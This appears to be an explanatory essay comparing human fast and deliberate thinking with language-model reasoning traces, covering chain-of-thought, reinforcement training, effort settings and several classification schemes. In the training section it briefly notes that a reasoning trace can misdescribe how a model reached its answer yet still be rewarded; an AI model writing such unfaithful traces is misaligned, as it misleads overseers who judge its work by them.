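# Fast and Deliberate Thinking in Generative AI Models, and Whether It Is Cognition

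## Fast and deliberate thinking in people and in language models

Generative AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer a question immediately, or they can write out a long stretch of working first. People often compare these two modes to fast and slow thinking in humans, drawing on a family of psychological theories called dual-process theory. A simple arithmetic problem illustrates the distinction. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

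A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. A person who could easily do this algebra may still say 10 cents. Shane Frederick made the puzzle one of the three questions in his cognitive reflection test in 2005. Another question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 minutes.

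### Two types of thinking in people

The distinction behind the test is much older. William James separated associative thought, which he believed only reproduces past experience, from true reasoning, which can cope with a situation that has no precedent. The modern theories of reasoning go back to work in the 1970s by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans on a card puzzle of Wason's. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that around 10% of people choose those two. People typically choose the A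 alone, or the A and the 3, which are the items that the rule mentions. They then defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task, so one process seems to have produced the choice and another the reasons for it.

Steven Sloman proposed in 1996 that an associative system and a rule-based system run side by side, each arriving at its own answer. In 1999, Keith Stanovich gathered the dozen or so existing theories and gave their two halves the neutral names System 1 and System 2. He and Richard West then studied why some people resist the tempting answer and others do not. Daniel Kahneman popularized the two names, first with Frederick and then in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Unlike Sloman, Kahneman holds that the fast process supplies a default answer and the slow process may or may not step in, and Evans and Stanovich agree with him. In the bat-and-ball problem, Sloman's theory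 has 10 cents and 5 cents competing, while on the default account 10 cents stands unless the person intervenes.

Evans and Stanovich have since dropped the names "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich introduced. "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, but the label covers various processes, including emotional regulation, implicit learning, and habits made automatic by practice. They now use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and they distinguish the defining features of each type from features that only tend to accompany it.

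Type 2 processing requires working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a task. It also supports hypothetical thinking. Stanovich calls the operation behind this cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposed situation separate from one's picture of the real one, so that supposing the ball costs 10 cents does not turn into believing that it does. Type 1 processing is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears and makes minimal demands on working memory. The other contrasts on the usual lists (fast and slow, parallel and serial, associative and rule-based, nonconscious and conscious) are correlates. Evans (2008) found that different theorists described such attributes in remarkably consistent ways. Five years later, he and Stanovich saw a problem with these lists, because readers had come to treat the attributes as if they must all occur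 together.

Speed is the correlate most likely to mislead. Someone who has seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before immediately gives the right answer, 5 cents, and may not work anything out. Estimates of the share of research participants who have already seen the test run from 44% to 51%. A person can also apply rules through working memory quickly and casually, which Evans and Stanovich still count as Type 2.

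An advantage of the working-memory criterion is that psychologists can test it by giving people something else to hold in mind. Some experiments use syllogisms. "No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes" is invalid but has a believable conclusion, and 71% of participants accepted arguments of this kind. Only 10% accepted equally invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as that some millionaires are not rich people. Under time pressure, or while also doing a memory task, people rely more on belief and less on logic. Their errors move towards what they already believe, whereas one would expect random guesses if the extra load only made the task harder. This is decent evidence for two types of thinking, although some critics think a single rule-based process could account for it.

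Evans and Stanovich also reject the idea that Type 1 processing is to blame for all bad thinking and that Type 2 processing yields correct answers, which they regard as perhaps the most persistent fallacy about these theories. How well Type 1 does depends largely on the environment. It does well where practice has tuned it to useful cues, and badly where there are no such cues or where someone has arranged them for profit, as in advertising or supermarket layouts. Type 2 has its own biases and may search selectively for supporting evidence. Results from the reflection test partly support this, since many people's first answer is right, while others reflect and still get it wrong.

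Evans and Stanovich use the word "mode" only for a style of Type 2 thinking, a style that can vary continuously from careless to careful. AI developers use the word more loosely, for whatever state a setting puts a product in.

### From one token to a chain of thought

A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, which its developers first train to predict text. It handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In one forward pass the network takes in all the tokens so far, represents each as a list of numbers, sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

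p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can choose. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If "10" and "5" are the only serious candidates after "the ball costs", with scores of 2 and 1, the system writes "10" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "10" approaches 100%. The draw uses no information about the right answer beyond what the scores already reflect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3, a model from 2020, often answered 10 cents.

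The stack of layers is as deep for the bat and ball as it is for the capital of France. A model that answers at once must therefore fit whatever working the question needs into the few passes that yield the answer. Writing down intermediate steps gets round this limit. Once the text contains "2x = 0.10", every later pass takes that line as input, and the next step can begin where the last one stopped. Text of this kind, which comes before the answer, is a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. In terms of probability, the model first draws a trace c for the question q and then an answer a:

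P(a | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) · P(a | q, c)

The sum runs over all the traces the model might write. The model benefits from writing a trace when sound traces are likely and lead to the right answer more reliably than a direct attempt would. The formula also implies that a bad trace can lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly. The formula does not show how much the answer depends on the trace's content, which only experiments can determine.

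A model generates each token of its reasoning trace with a forward pass through the same network that gives the immediate answer. Mechanically, the slow mode is the fast one repeated many times, with its own output as input. This is a reason for some caution about comparing the two modes to two systems of human thinking.

Jason Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a prompt alone could produce such traces. They placed a few examples with worked steps before the question, and the model then wrote out its own steps, often with better results than when it answered directly. This chain-of-thought prompting did not change the network. Reasoning models, however, came from further training. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its parameters and training method.

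The training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and its developers strengthen whatever earns a reward. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes several attempts at each question, every one a trace followed by an answer. In the simplest version the program gives an attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's method then measures each attempt against the others on the same question:

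A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Updating the parameters raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive A_i and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative A_i. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an A_i of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore depends on questions that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

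Nobody grades the steps in this scheme. Checking a result or abandoning a bad start becomes more common only to the extent that traces containing it end in right answers more often. DeepSeek reported that in R1-Zero, a version trained this way without first learning from worked examples, traces grew longer during training and began to include second looks at earlier steps. That result is striking, but the network had already learned from a great deal of human writing in which people correct themselves. One drawback of not grading the steps is that a trace can misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still receive the full reward, as long as the answer is right.

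### Reasoning effort in current models

By 2026 the major developers let customers adjust how much work a model does before it answers, through a setting usually called reasoning effort. The levels in the table come from OpenAI's and Google's documentation, Anthropic's *Effort* guide and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page.

| Developer | Levels | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; each model supports some of these | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject "none" |
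| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Claude Opus 5.5 has no off switch for thinking; Claude Haiku 5.5 has one, at high effort or below |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high; each model supports some of these | Gemini 3.6 Flash goes down to minimal, Gemini 3.7 Flash only to low |
| DeepSeek | low, high, max | Users can switch thinking off; it is on by default |

Anthropic describes its effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise presents its thinking levels as relative guidelines. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the service writes the effort value into the prompt, which helps explain why the setting isn't a strict limit. Claude receives the value as input, along with the question, and training has presumably tied each value to a certain amount of working. Users can also influence how much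 the model thinks with an ordinary sentence in the prompt. Anthropic suggests adding a request to think hard or to answer without deliberating, though it notes that the second does not reliably work on Haiku 5.5.

OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and advises developers to set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. It charges customers for the reasoning tokens but does not return the raw text. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, depending on a display setting. Anyone who judges a model's reasoning by reading its displayed thinking may therefore be judging a paraphrase of the trace.

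Halimeh and colleagues think that people shift between fast and deliberate thinking as the situation demands, whereas training and configuration typically fix how much a model reasons. The documentation of newer models suggests that this contrast is too sharp. According to Anthropic, Claude may skip the reasoning trace at any effort level, so within the same conversation it answers a simple factual question directly but produces a long trace for a tricky bug. OpenAI also describes its models as spending fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Configuration influences how much a model reasons, but much also depends on the input. This does not show that the model notices a doubtful first answer and intervenes, as the default account requires of a person, because a learned association between kinds of question and lengths of trace would produce the same behaviour.

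The cleanest way to find out what a trace contributes is to run the same model with and without it. Researchers can no longer make this simple comparison with GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which have lost the "none" setting. They can still make it with DeepSeek's model, with Haiku 5.5, or with GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI keeps "none" available.

Halimeh and colleagues made a similar comparison using six somewhat earlier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used a configuration without reasoning to represent System 1 and one with high reasoning to represent System 2. In an online grocery shop, 3,600 simulated shoppers picked one product in each of six categories. Some shoppers saw a preselected product, others saw a social-influence cue, and a control group saw neither. On average, more reasoning made the preselected product less effective and the social cue more effective. The first change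 was concentrated in the providers' flagship models and the second in their smaller ones, so neither appears to be a general effect of reasoning. The results do fit the warning that deliberate thinking is not the same as correct thinking. The researchers apply the dual-process analogy only to observable behaviour and do not claim that the models possess either system.

### Four questions that run together

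Disputes over whether a model "really thinks" or "only predicts the next word" tend to mix up four questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Whether a system reasons depends on how it reaches its conclusions. Deliberate reasoning here means working through intermediate steps that bear on one another and that the reasoner can revise. A model reasons in this sense if it sets up an equation for the bat-and-ball puzzle, solves it, and answers 5 cents because of that solution. It is not reasoning if it reproduces a solution it absorbed from the web, even though it prints the same answer and might print the same equation. The opposite of deliberate reasoning is pattern completion, which means producing whatever continuation best fits learned regularities.

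Whether a language model has cognition is a wider question than whether it reasons. Recognising a face is part of human cognition but involves no deliberate reasoning, and the same is true of most of what Evans and Stanovich class as Type 1. Proving that language models never reason would therefore not show that they lack cognition. Someone who thinks cognition requires a body or lasting memory would also not accept reasoning alone as proof of it. The answer depends a good deal on whether functionalism is right, the view that a state or process is mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

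A system could also reason, and have cognition, without thinking as humans do. Human Type 2 processing depends on working memory, which has very limited capacity. A model's trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and later passes can draw directly on the earlier text. The two may therefore do the same job with quite different resources. Similar mistakes can also be misleading. A model that answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem makes a human mistake, but it may have picked up the mistake from human text rather than from anything like a human intuition.

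Consciousness, meaning whether there is any inner experience, is not the subject here. Even in people, Evans and Stanovich decline to define deliberate thinking by consciousness. They treat consciousness as a correlate, find its definitions vague and disputable, and hold that both types of processing have conscious and nonconscious aspects. One can therefore ask what a chain of thought does, and whether doing it amounts to reasoning or cognition, without first deciding whether the model feels anything. The word "thinking", which developers now use to label settings, is used here without any claim about consciousness.

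## How machine thinking has been classified

Researchers have classified different aspects of machine thinking. Some list abilities, such as deduction or pattern recognition, and ask which of them a model has. Others distinguish ways of running a model, such as "fast" and "slow", or label the individual steps of a reasoning trace. The same terms (reflection, planning, System 2) appear in all of these schemes, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

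### Abilities

Charles Fadel, chair of the Center for Curriculum Redesign, and Alexis Black listed human modes of thinking and judged how well generative AI can reproduce each one. Fadel presented the results in *Does Present-Day GenAI Actually Reason?* (2025), a Turing Post article he wrote with Ksenia Se. In Fadel and Black's assessment, models excel at computational thinking, pattern recognition, sequential thinking and convergent thinking (settling on the best solution to a given problem). Models partly manage induction, deduction, analogy, strategy and abduction (inferring the most plausible explanation), but fail or do poorly at reflective, holistic, emotional, creative and integrative thinking. Fadel concludes that generative AI shows some reasoning-like behaviour but does not truly reason in a human sense.

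Fadel defines reasoning as, among other things, "a conscious cognitive process". Anyone who accepts this definition and believes that language models are not conscious must conclude that they cannot reason, however good their inferences are. The same article also gives a shorter definition that does not mention consciousness, on which reasoning is thinking through facts or premises to reach explanations, inferences or decisions. A model that gets from 2x = 0.10 to 5 cents could be said to meet this second definition. It is unclear which of the two definitions the verdicts rest on.

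The article also reports no tests of the models. It justifies each verdict in one sentence, and some of these justifications look doubtful given what systems have done. On deduction, for example, it claims that AI can apply formal logic only when someone explicitly programs it to. Nobody programmed rules of inference into DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month before the article. Yet Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, report right answers in 810 of 931 traces on past problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Many of those problems may have been in R1's training data. R1 got only half of thirty contest problems from 2025 right, but even that is hard to reconcile with an inability to deduce without explicit programming.

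The article's verdict on reflection was also too strong. It lists as a limitation that AI cannot evaluate its own reasoning process, but in early 2025 a fair verdict would have been that AI seldom does it well. Chen, Wu and colleagues reproduce an R1 trace in which one step identifies a contradiction in a geometry problem: a quadrilateral has an area of 288, but the triangle that contains it has an area of only 81. The next step traces the 81 to coordinates that serve only to draw the figure, and R1 then starts again without them. At least as written, this is an evaluation of earlier reasoning. Such passages are rare in R1's traces, and the researchers found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2, a newer model.

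Better models could not so easily overturn the verdicts that AI fails at emotional and creative thinking. According to the article, AI fails at emotional thinking because it does not experience emotions, which again raises the question of consciousness. It fails at creative thinking because it recombines existing ideas, but this argument needs a standard of originality by which human inventors do more than that. Psychometric profiles at least use tests, scoring models on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure.

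### Ways of running a model

Most people who classify models by how they run use two categories, fast and slow. *DynamicMind* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, called normal. All three modes use the same network and parameters, and only the instructions before the question differ. In fast mode, the model gets instructions to answer intuitively and effortlessly. In slow mode, it gets instructions to break the problem into small parts, support each step and check the result. In normal mode, it gets little more than the task.

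The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Mode | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: tokens written | Commonsense questions: accuracy | Commonsense questions: tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15.1% | 10 | 62.6% | 7 |
| Normal | 65.1% | 377 | 64.4% | 8 |
| Slow | 66.1% | 646 | 70.7% | 298 |

In the normal mode, the length of the model's response varies with the question. The model writes about as little as in the fast mode on commonsense questions, but hundreds of tokens on mathematics without being instructed to. It is therefore more natural to describe the fast and slow instructions as each overriding this varying default than to place the normal mode halfway between them.

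A small separate program, the router, reads each question and picks a mode. To train it, Li and colleagues needed to know which mode suits which question. They ran about 39,000 questions ten times in each mode and calculated what they call thinking density:

E = accuracy / (average tokens)^α

The exponent α sets how heavily tokens count, and they used α = 1. They trained the router to choose the mode with the highest E. Suppose the fast mode is right once in ten attempts and writes 10 tokens each time, so its E is 0.1/10 = 0.01. If the normal mode is right every time but writes 377 tokens, its E is 1/377, or about 0.003. The question then counts as one for fast thinking, although the fast answer is wrong nine times out of ten. The router therefore learns which mode gives the most correct answers per token. This is useful to a company paying by the token, but it does not show what kind of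 thinking a question requires, and a different α would sort the questions differently.

Across four groups of tests, Llama with the router averaged 62.4% using 95 tokens per question. Always using the normal mode gave 62.0% with 116 tokens, and always using the slow mode gave 67.6% with 408, so the router mainly saves tokens. The router chooses the mode outside the language model, in what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. People who compare DynamicMind to a person who recognises that a problem needs more thought are therefore comparing that person to the model and its harness together.

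In colloquium slides, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) drew the distinction differently, between two modes of a possible autonomous system made of separate modules. In Mode-1, a perception module turns the input x into an estimate of the current state of the world, s[0] = Enc(x), and a policy module turns that estimate directly into an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), this reactive process does not use the system's world model or cost module, and the modes are named by analogy with Kahneman's two systems.

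Mode-2 puts planning between perception and action. The system considers a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the state that each would lead to, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores the predicted states, and the system looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ_t C(s[t]) over a[0], a[1], …

A robot that jerks its gripper back from a hot surface would be in Mode-1. If it compared the likely results of several ways of carrying a full cup across a room and then chose one, it would be in Mode-2. LeCun uses "reasoning" broadly for this kind of minimisation, so a system can reason in his sense without producing words.

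LeCun's modes describe a machine he would like someone to build, and they fit existing language models rather awkwardly. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, objected that most machine-learning systems perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output and therefore cannot reason or plan. Reasoning traces partly answer this objection, because a model that writes a longer trace performs more steps. They do not make a language model a Mode-2 system, because ordinary text generation has no separate world model and does not minimise a cost over predicted outcomes, although a trace might compare outcomes in words. DynamicMind's slow mode, which is a set of instructions, is not Mode-2 either, however much the model writes.

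### Two uses of "System 1"

People apply the label "System 1" to opposite things. It commonly means a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) aligns OpenAI's GPT models, such as GPT-4o, with System 1 and its reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, with System 2, based on whether the model generates reasoning tokens before its final answer.

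Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, draws the line between System 1 and System 2 differently. He calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. He defines a System 1 model as one that turns an input directly into a structured decision, such as yes or no, a choice from a list or a score from 1 to 5, in one or a few forward passes. He is interested in practical tasks such as sorting emails or routing support tickets, where the extra prose is unnecessary. He puts the usual delay for a language model at between half a second and five seconds, while a specialised decision model can take 10 to 70 milliseconds.

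If GPT-4o answers the bat-and-ball question with only "5 cents", the answer is System 1 in the common usage, because the model did no reasoning before it. Roitman classifies the same answer as System 2, because the model generated the words one after another. Roitman's System 1 includes an email filter that returns a 97% probability of spam, which the common usage doesn't cover because it classifies only generative models. The sentence "System 1 models cannot do arithmetic" could therefore refer to GPT-4o or a spam filter, depending on the usage.

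Neither criterion matches Evans and Stanovich's, which is the need for working memory. Roitman draws the border by speed and serial order, which Evans and Stanovich count only as correlates. The common usage comes somewhat closer, since a model can keep intermediate results in a trace, but it doesn't work for classifying whole models. GPT-4o can also write out its steps when asked, so its label would have to change with the prompt.

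In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the common usage but adopt one close to Roitman's. They tested 30 models on decisions such as whether a message is phishing or whether a task is complete. Their "System-1 models" return a probability for every option in one forward pass and write no text. One of these is OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna also appears among the ordinary language models, where it writes its probabilities out as text, so its label depends on the interface the researchers used. It answered 71.2% of the non-agentic questions correctly as a language model and 68.6% through the Decisions API.

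The way the researchers tested open language models makes the distinction even less clear. They ended the prompt where the answer should begin, took the model's next-token probability for each option's label from a single forward pass, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. The open models gave their decisions in one pass with thinking switched off, except for the gpt-oss models, which always reason first, and one diffusion model, which works differently. Models tested this way did what a System-1 model does, though the benchmark classes them as language models.

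On non-agentic questions, the best single-pass systems, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Jev, scored 73.0% and 72.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, scored 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. On long tasks in simulated environments, where each decision affects the next, Google's Gemma-4-31B succeeded most often, at 32.9%, while four small System-1 models managed at most 3.1%. Gemma, like the small models, ran without a reasoning trace, so this gap does not show that long tasks need deliberate reasoning. It is more likely to come from the models' size and general training than from any difference between fast and slow thinking.

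Two other numbered labels, "System 0" and Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's "System 3," describe the role AI plays in its users' thinking rather than the models themselves.

### Steps inside a trace

A label for a whole model or setting doesn't describe what happens within a long reasoning trace. R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read, and Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that most of them follow the same course. The model first restates the problem. In the next stage, called the bloom cycle, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a provisional answer. It then reconsiders something in that first attempt in reconstruction cycles, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it settles on an answer, usually with some expression of confidence.

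To check the scheme, the researchers gave GPT-4o their rules and some human-labelled examples, had it annotate 400 traces, and inspected the results by hand. The traces came in equal numbers from four kinds of task: mathematics, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. R1 defined the problem at about the same length in all four. The main difference was in the reconstruction cycles, where R1 goes back over its earlier conclusions.

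In one trace, the model counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Treating the three as a block leaves six units, which can be arranged around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders, so the answer is 720. The model reaches this answer in the first cycle. In the second, it fixes Pierre's seat and gets 2 × 5! = 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. It repeats the 240 calculation in the thirteenth cycle and gets 480 by a different approach in the twentieth.

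Marjanović and colleagues call the repeated return to ideas already examined rumination. They measure it by the share of five-word sequences that recur in a trace and by the variety of its vocabulary:

H = −Σ_w p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here p(w) is the fraction of the trace's N words that are w, and a low H means a repetitive trace. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated itself more and used a less varied vocabulary.

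The researchers also compared these stages with accounts of human problem-solving and found two differences relevant to the dual-process comparison. People often begin with a quick answer from a rule of thumb, while R1 usually starts working through the problem without writing one down. If the default account of human thinking is right, the trace lacks the quick answer that deliberate thinking is supposed to correct, though one could be present in the network's activations without appearing in the text. People also monitor their progress and change course when it goes badly, whereas R1 repeatedly expresses confidence in its work and then re-examines it. The researchers take this as a sign that these remarks do not accurately reflect its progress.

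The four stages are not necessarily the natural form of machine reasoning. The researchers found a similar process in the Chinese model Qwen3 but a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also point out that DeepSeek filtered some of R1's training examples and had people correct them, so R1 may have learned its humanlike manner from those examples.

Chen, Wu and colleagues thought four categories were too coarse. For example, "reflection" could mean repeating a sum or discovering why an approach failed, and these may have very different effects. Their scheme has seventeen categories in five groups.

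| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Analysis | defining the problem; structuring it; organising information already obtained |
| Inference | deduction; induction; abduction |
| Judgment | selecting a principle; comparing alternatives; deciding on a conclusion |
| Suggestion | planning a strategy; changing branch; generating a hypothesis; recalling an analogy |
| Reflection | self-monitoring; counterfactual thinking; attributing causes; regulating strategy |

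The researchers counted each paragraph of a trace as a step, which gave 277,534 steps from mathematics problems. They labelled 9,841 of these themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. To bring Gemini's labels closer to their own, they used a program that repeatedly revised Gemini's instructions. In each round, the program turned Gemini's mistakes into written tips, combined the better sets of instructions and discarded the weaker ones.

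The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate one would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With all the labels pooled, Gemini and the researchers reached 0.811, which is high. When every category counts equally, however, the figure falls to 0.594, because agreement was poor on rare categories, including counterfactual thinking and attributing causes. Unfortunately, those are among the categories that matter most for deciding whether a model really reflects.

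Successful traces contained more steps that organised earlier information, for instance by restating a result that the next step needed. This is plausible, since a model can fail to use a condition it wrote down much earlier. But the evidence is weaker than the number of steps suggests, because the number of traces limits the comparison. The paper's text gives the gap between right and wrong traces as more than 4 percentage points, whereas a table comparing human and machine labels gives 1.1. In the human-labelled part, which has fifteen right and fifteen wrong traces, the interval for the difference runs from −6.7 to +9.4 points, so the difference could go in either direction.

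A clearer result is that guesses came later in failed traces than in successful ones. On average, hypotheses appeared 35% of the way through successful traces and 47% of the way through failed ones, while analogies appeared at 40% and 48%. In one failed trace on a Sudoku-like counting problem, R1 recalls a formula from supposed references, accepts it "for now", and soon settles on a wrong answer, mentioning the time it has spent. Late guessing may not be what causes the failures, since a model has more reason to guess after its earlier attempts have failed. Chen, Wu and colleagues allow for this explanation.

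Their most useful finding is about how models check their own answers. After reaching an answer, R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, often write a passage checking it. R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut off the trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to examine what had caused the error, what might have gone differently and how to change its strategy. This produced right answers in 43 cases, so the models could evidently correct more errors than they did unprompted. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the experiment does not show how often the same prompting would change a right answer to a wrong one.

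All these labels describe what a passage looks like. "Let me check that" counts as self-monitoring whether or not anything later depends on the check. Some schemes also include labels that can't be determined from the text alone. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a language model marks whether a piece of reasoning contains a lucky guess or a rationalisation after the fact, both of which depend on how the answer was actually produced. Chen, Wu and colleagues use human cognitive processes only as templates for describing text. They also ran a more direct test on ten questions, replacing steps with incompatible ones and letting the model continue from there. Many steps had little estimated effect on success. Their labels could not have shown this, since a step with little effect and a necessary one may belong to the same category.

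### The classifications compared

| Classification | What it sorts | By what test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadel and Black's modes, in Turing Post | Abilities | The authors' judgment, with a definition that requires consciousness | Which kinds of thinking a claim about AI leaves out | Whether models reason, since the definition decides it |
| GPT models against reasoning models, in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* | Models | Whether the model writes reasoning tokens before the answer | What extra reasoning text goes along with | Whether two kinds of process are at work |
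| Fast, normal and slow, from Li and colleagues | Instructions to one model | Correct answers per token | Which setting is economical for a question | What kind of thinking the question needs |
| Mode-1 and Mode-2, from LeCun | Designs for an autonomous system | Whether it plans with a world model and a cost | What a planning system would need | Where an ordinary reasoning model belongs |
| System 1 decision models, from Roitman | Models and their outputs | Whether a decision comes from one or a few passes | Where software can do without generated text | Whether the decision resembles human intuition |
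| Four stages, from Marjanović and colleagues | Stretches of a trace | Wording and position | How a trace is organised and where it repeats itself | Whether other models reason the same way |
| Seventeen categories, from Chen, Wu and colleagues | Single steps of a trace | Human and machine labelling | Which steps accompany right and wrong answers | Whether a labelled step helped to produce the answer |

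## The case that machine reasoning is closer to retrieval than to thought

A trace can contain passages that look like deduction, planning and self-checking even if the model is doing something closer to recall. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks this is roughly what happens. His background is in planning algorithms, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal and can guarantee that the result is correct, and he holds language models to the same standard.

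### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts of which words followed which in a body of text. Kambhampati contrasts language models with databases, which return stored entries exactly. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word and mixes material as it goes, so it is not guaranteed to reproduce even a text it was trained on. He calls this approximate retrieval and thinks the mixing explains both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements.

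Kambhampati wrote this before OpenAI released o1, and he saw no compelling reason at the time to believe that language models reason or plan. He has since extended the account to reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He argues that a reasoning model is a language model with more specific training and "no extra magic". In his view, such a model still retrieves approximately, but its training material now includes a great many worked solutions. He doubts that it describes its own reasoning step by step before answering, because that would be much harder for a system with this training than guessing the solution.

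On this account, the intermediate tokens change the context so that a correct continuation becomes more likely. Kambhampati compares them to words people mumble to jog their memory. Related words may help, but the choice of words hardly matters if they prompt a useful memory. A model might write "let the ball cost x" because similar lines often came before correct solutions in its training data, and that line then makes "5 cents" a more likely ending.

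The training signal comes from domains where answers can be checked, such as code and mathematics. Kambhampati thinks that with enough examples of what the steps look like, the model can piece together a plausible result for someone to verify, without needing to learn a general reasoning procedure.

He places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He treats this as a working hypothesis and grants that the models work. In May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, he commented that "we are in wondrous times".

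That result is also awkward for his view. Nobody had solved the problem, so the model had no stored solution to retrieve. It may have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, so calling it "retrieval" explains little. The published record doesn't establish how the model solved the problem, because OpenAI released only a summary of the trace, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

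### What the intermediate tokens are for

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces is wishful and supported by little concrete evidence. They also think these names give users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work. They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace", which leave open what the text does.

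DeepSeek took the growing length of its model's traces during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the training method divides the final reward equally among the tokens, which by itself encourages longer traces. Longer traces are therefore weak evidence of better thinking, although the accompanying rise in accuracy still needs an explanation.

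They also reject DeepSeek's interpretation of an "aha moment" in one trace. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change of mind. They argue that the model has no such internal state, because its next pass differs from the last only by one additional input token. That difference doesn't rule out an internal change, since the pass that produced "aha" may have detected a contradiction between two earlier lines and produced the word as a result. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out.

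As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to supply for itself. For a task T and an added text PA, the addition is useful if

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

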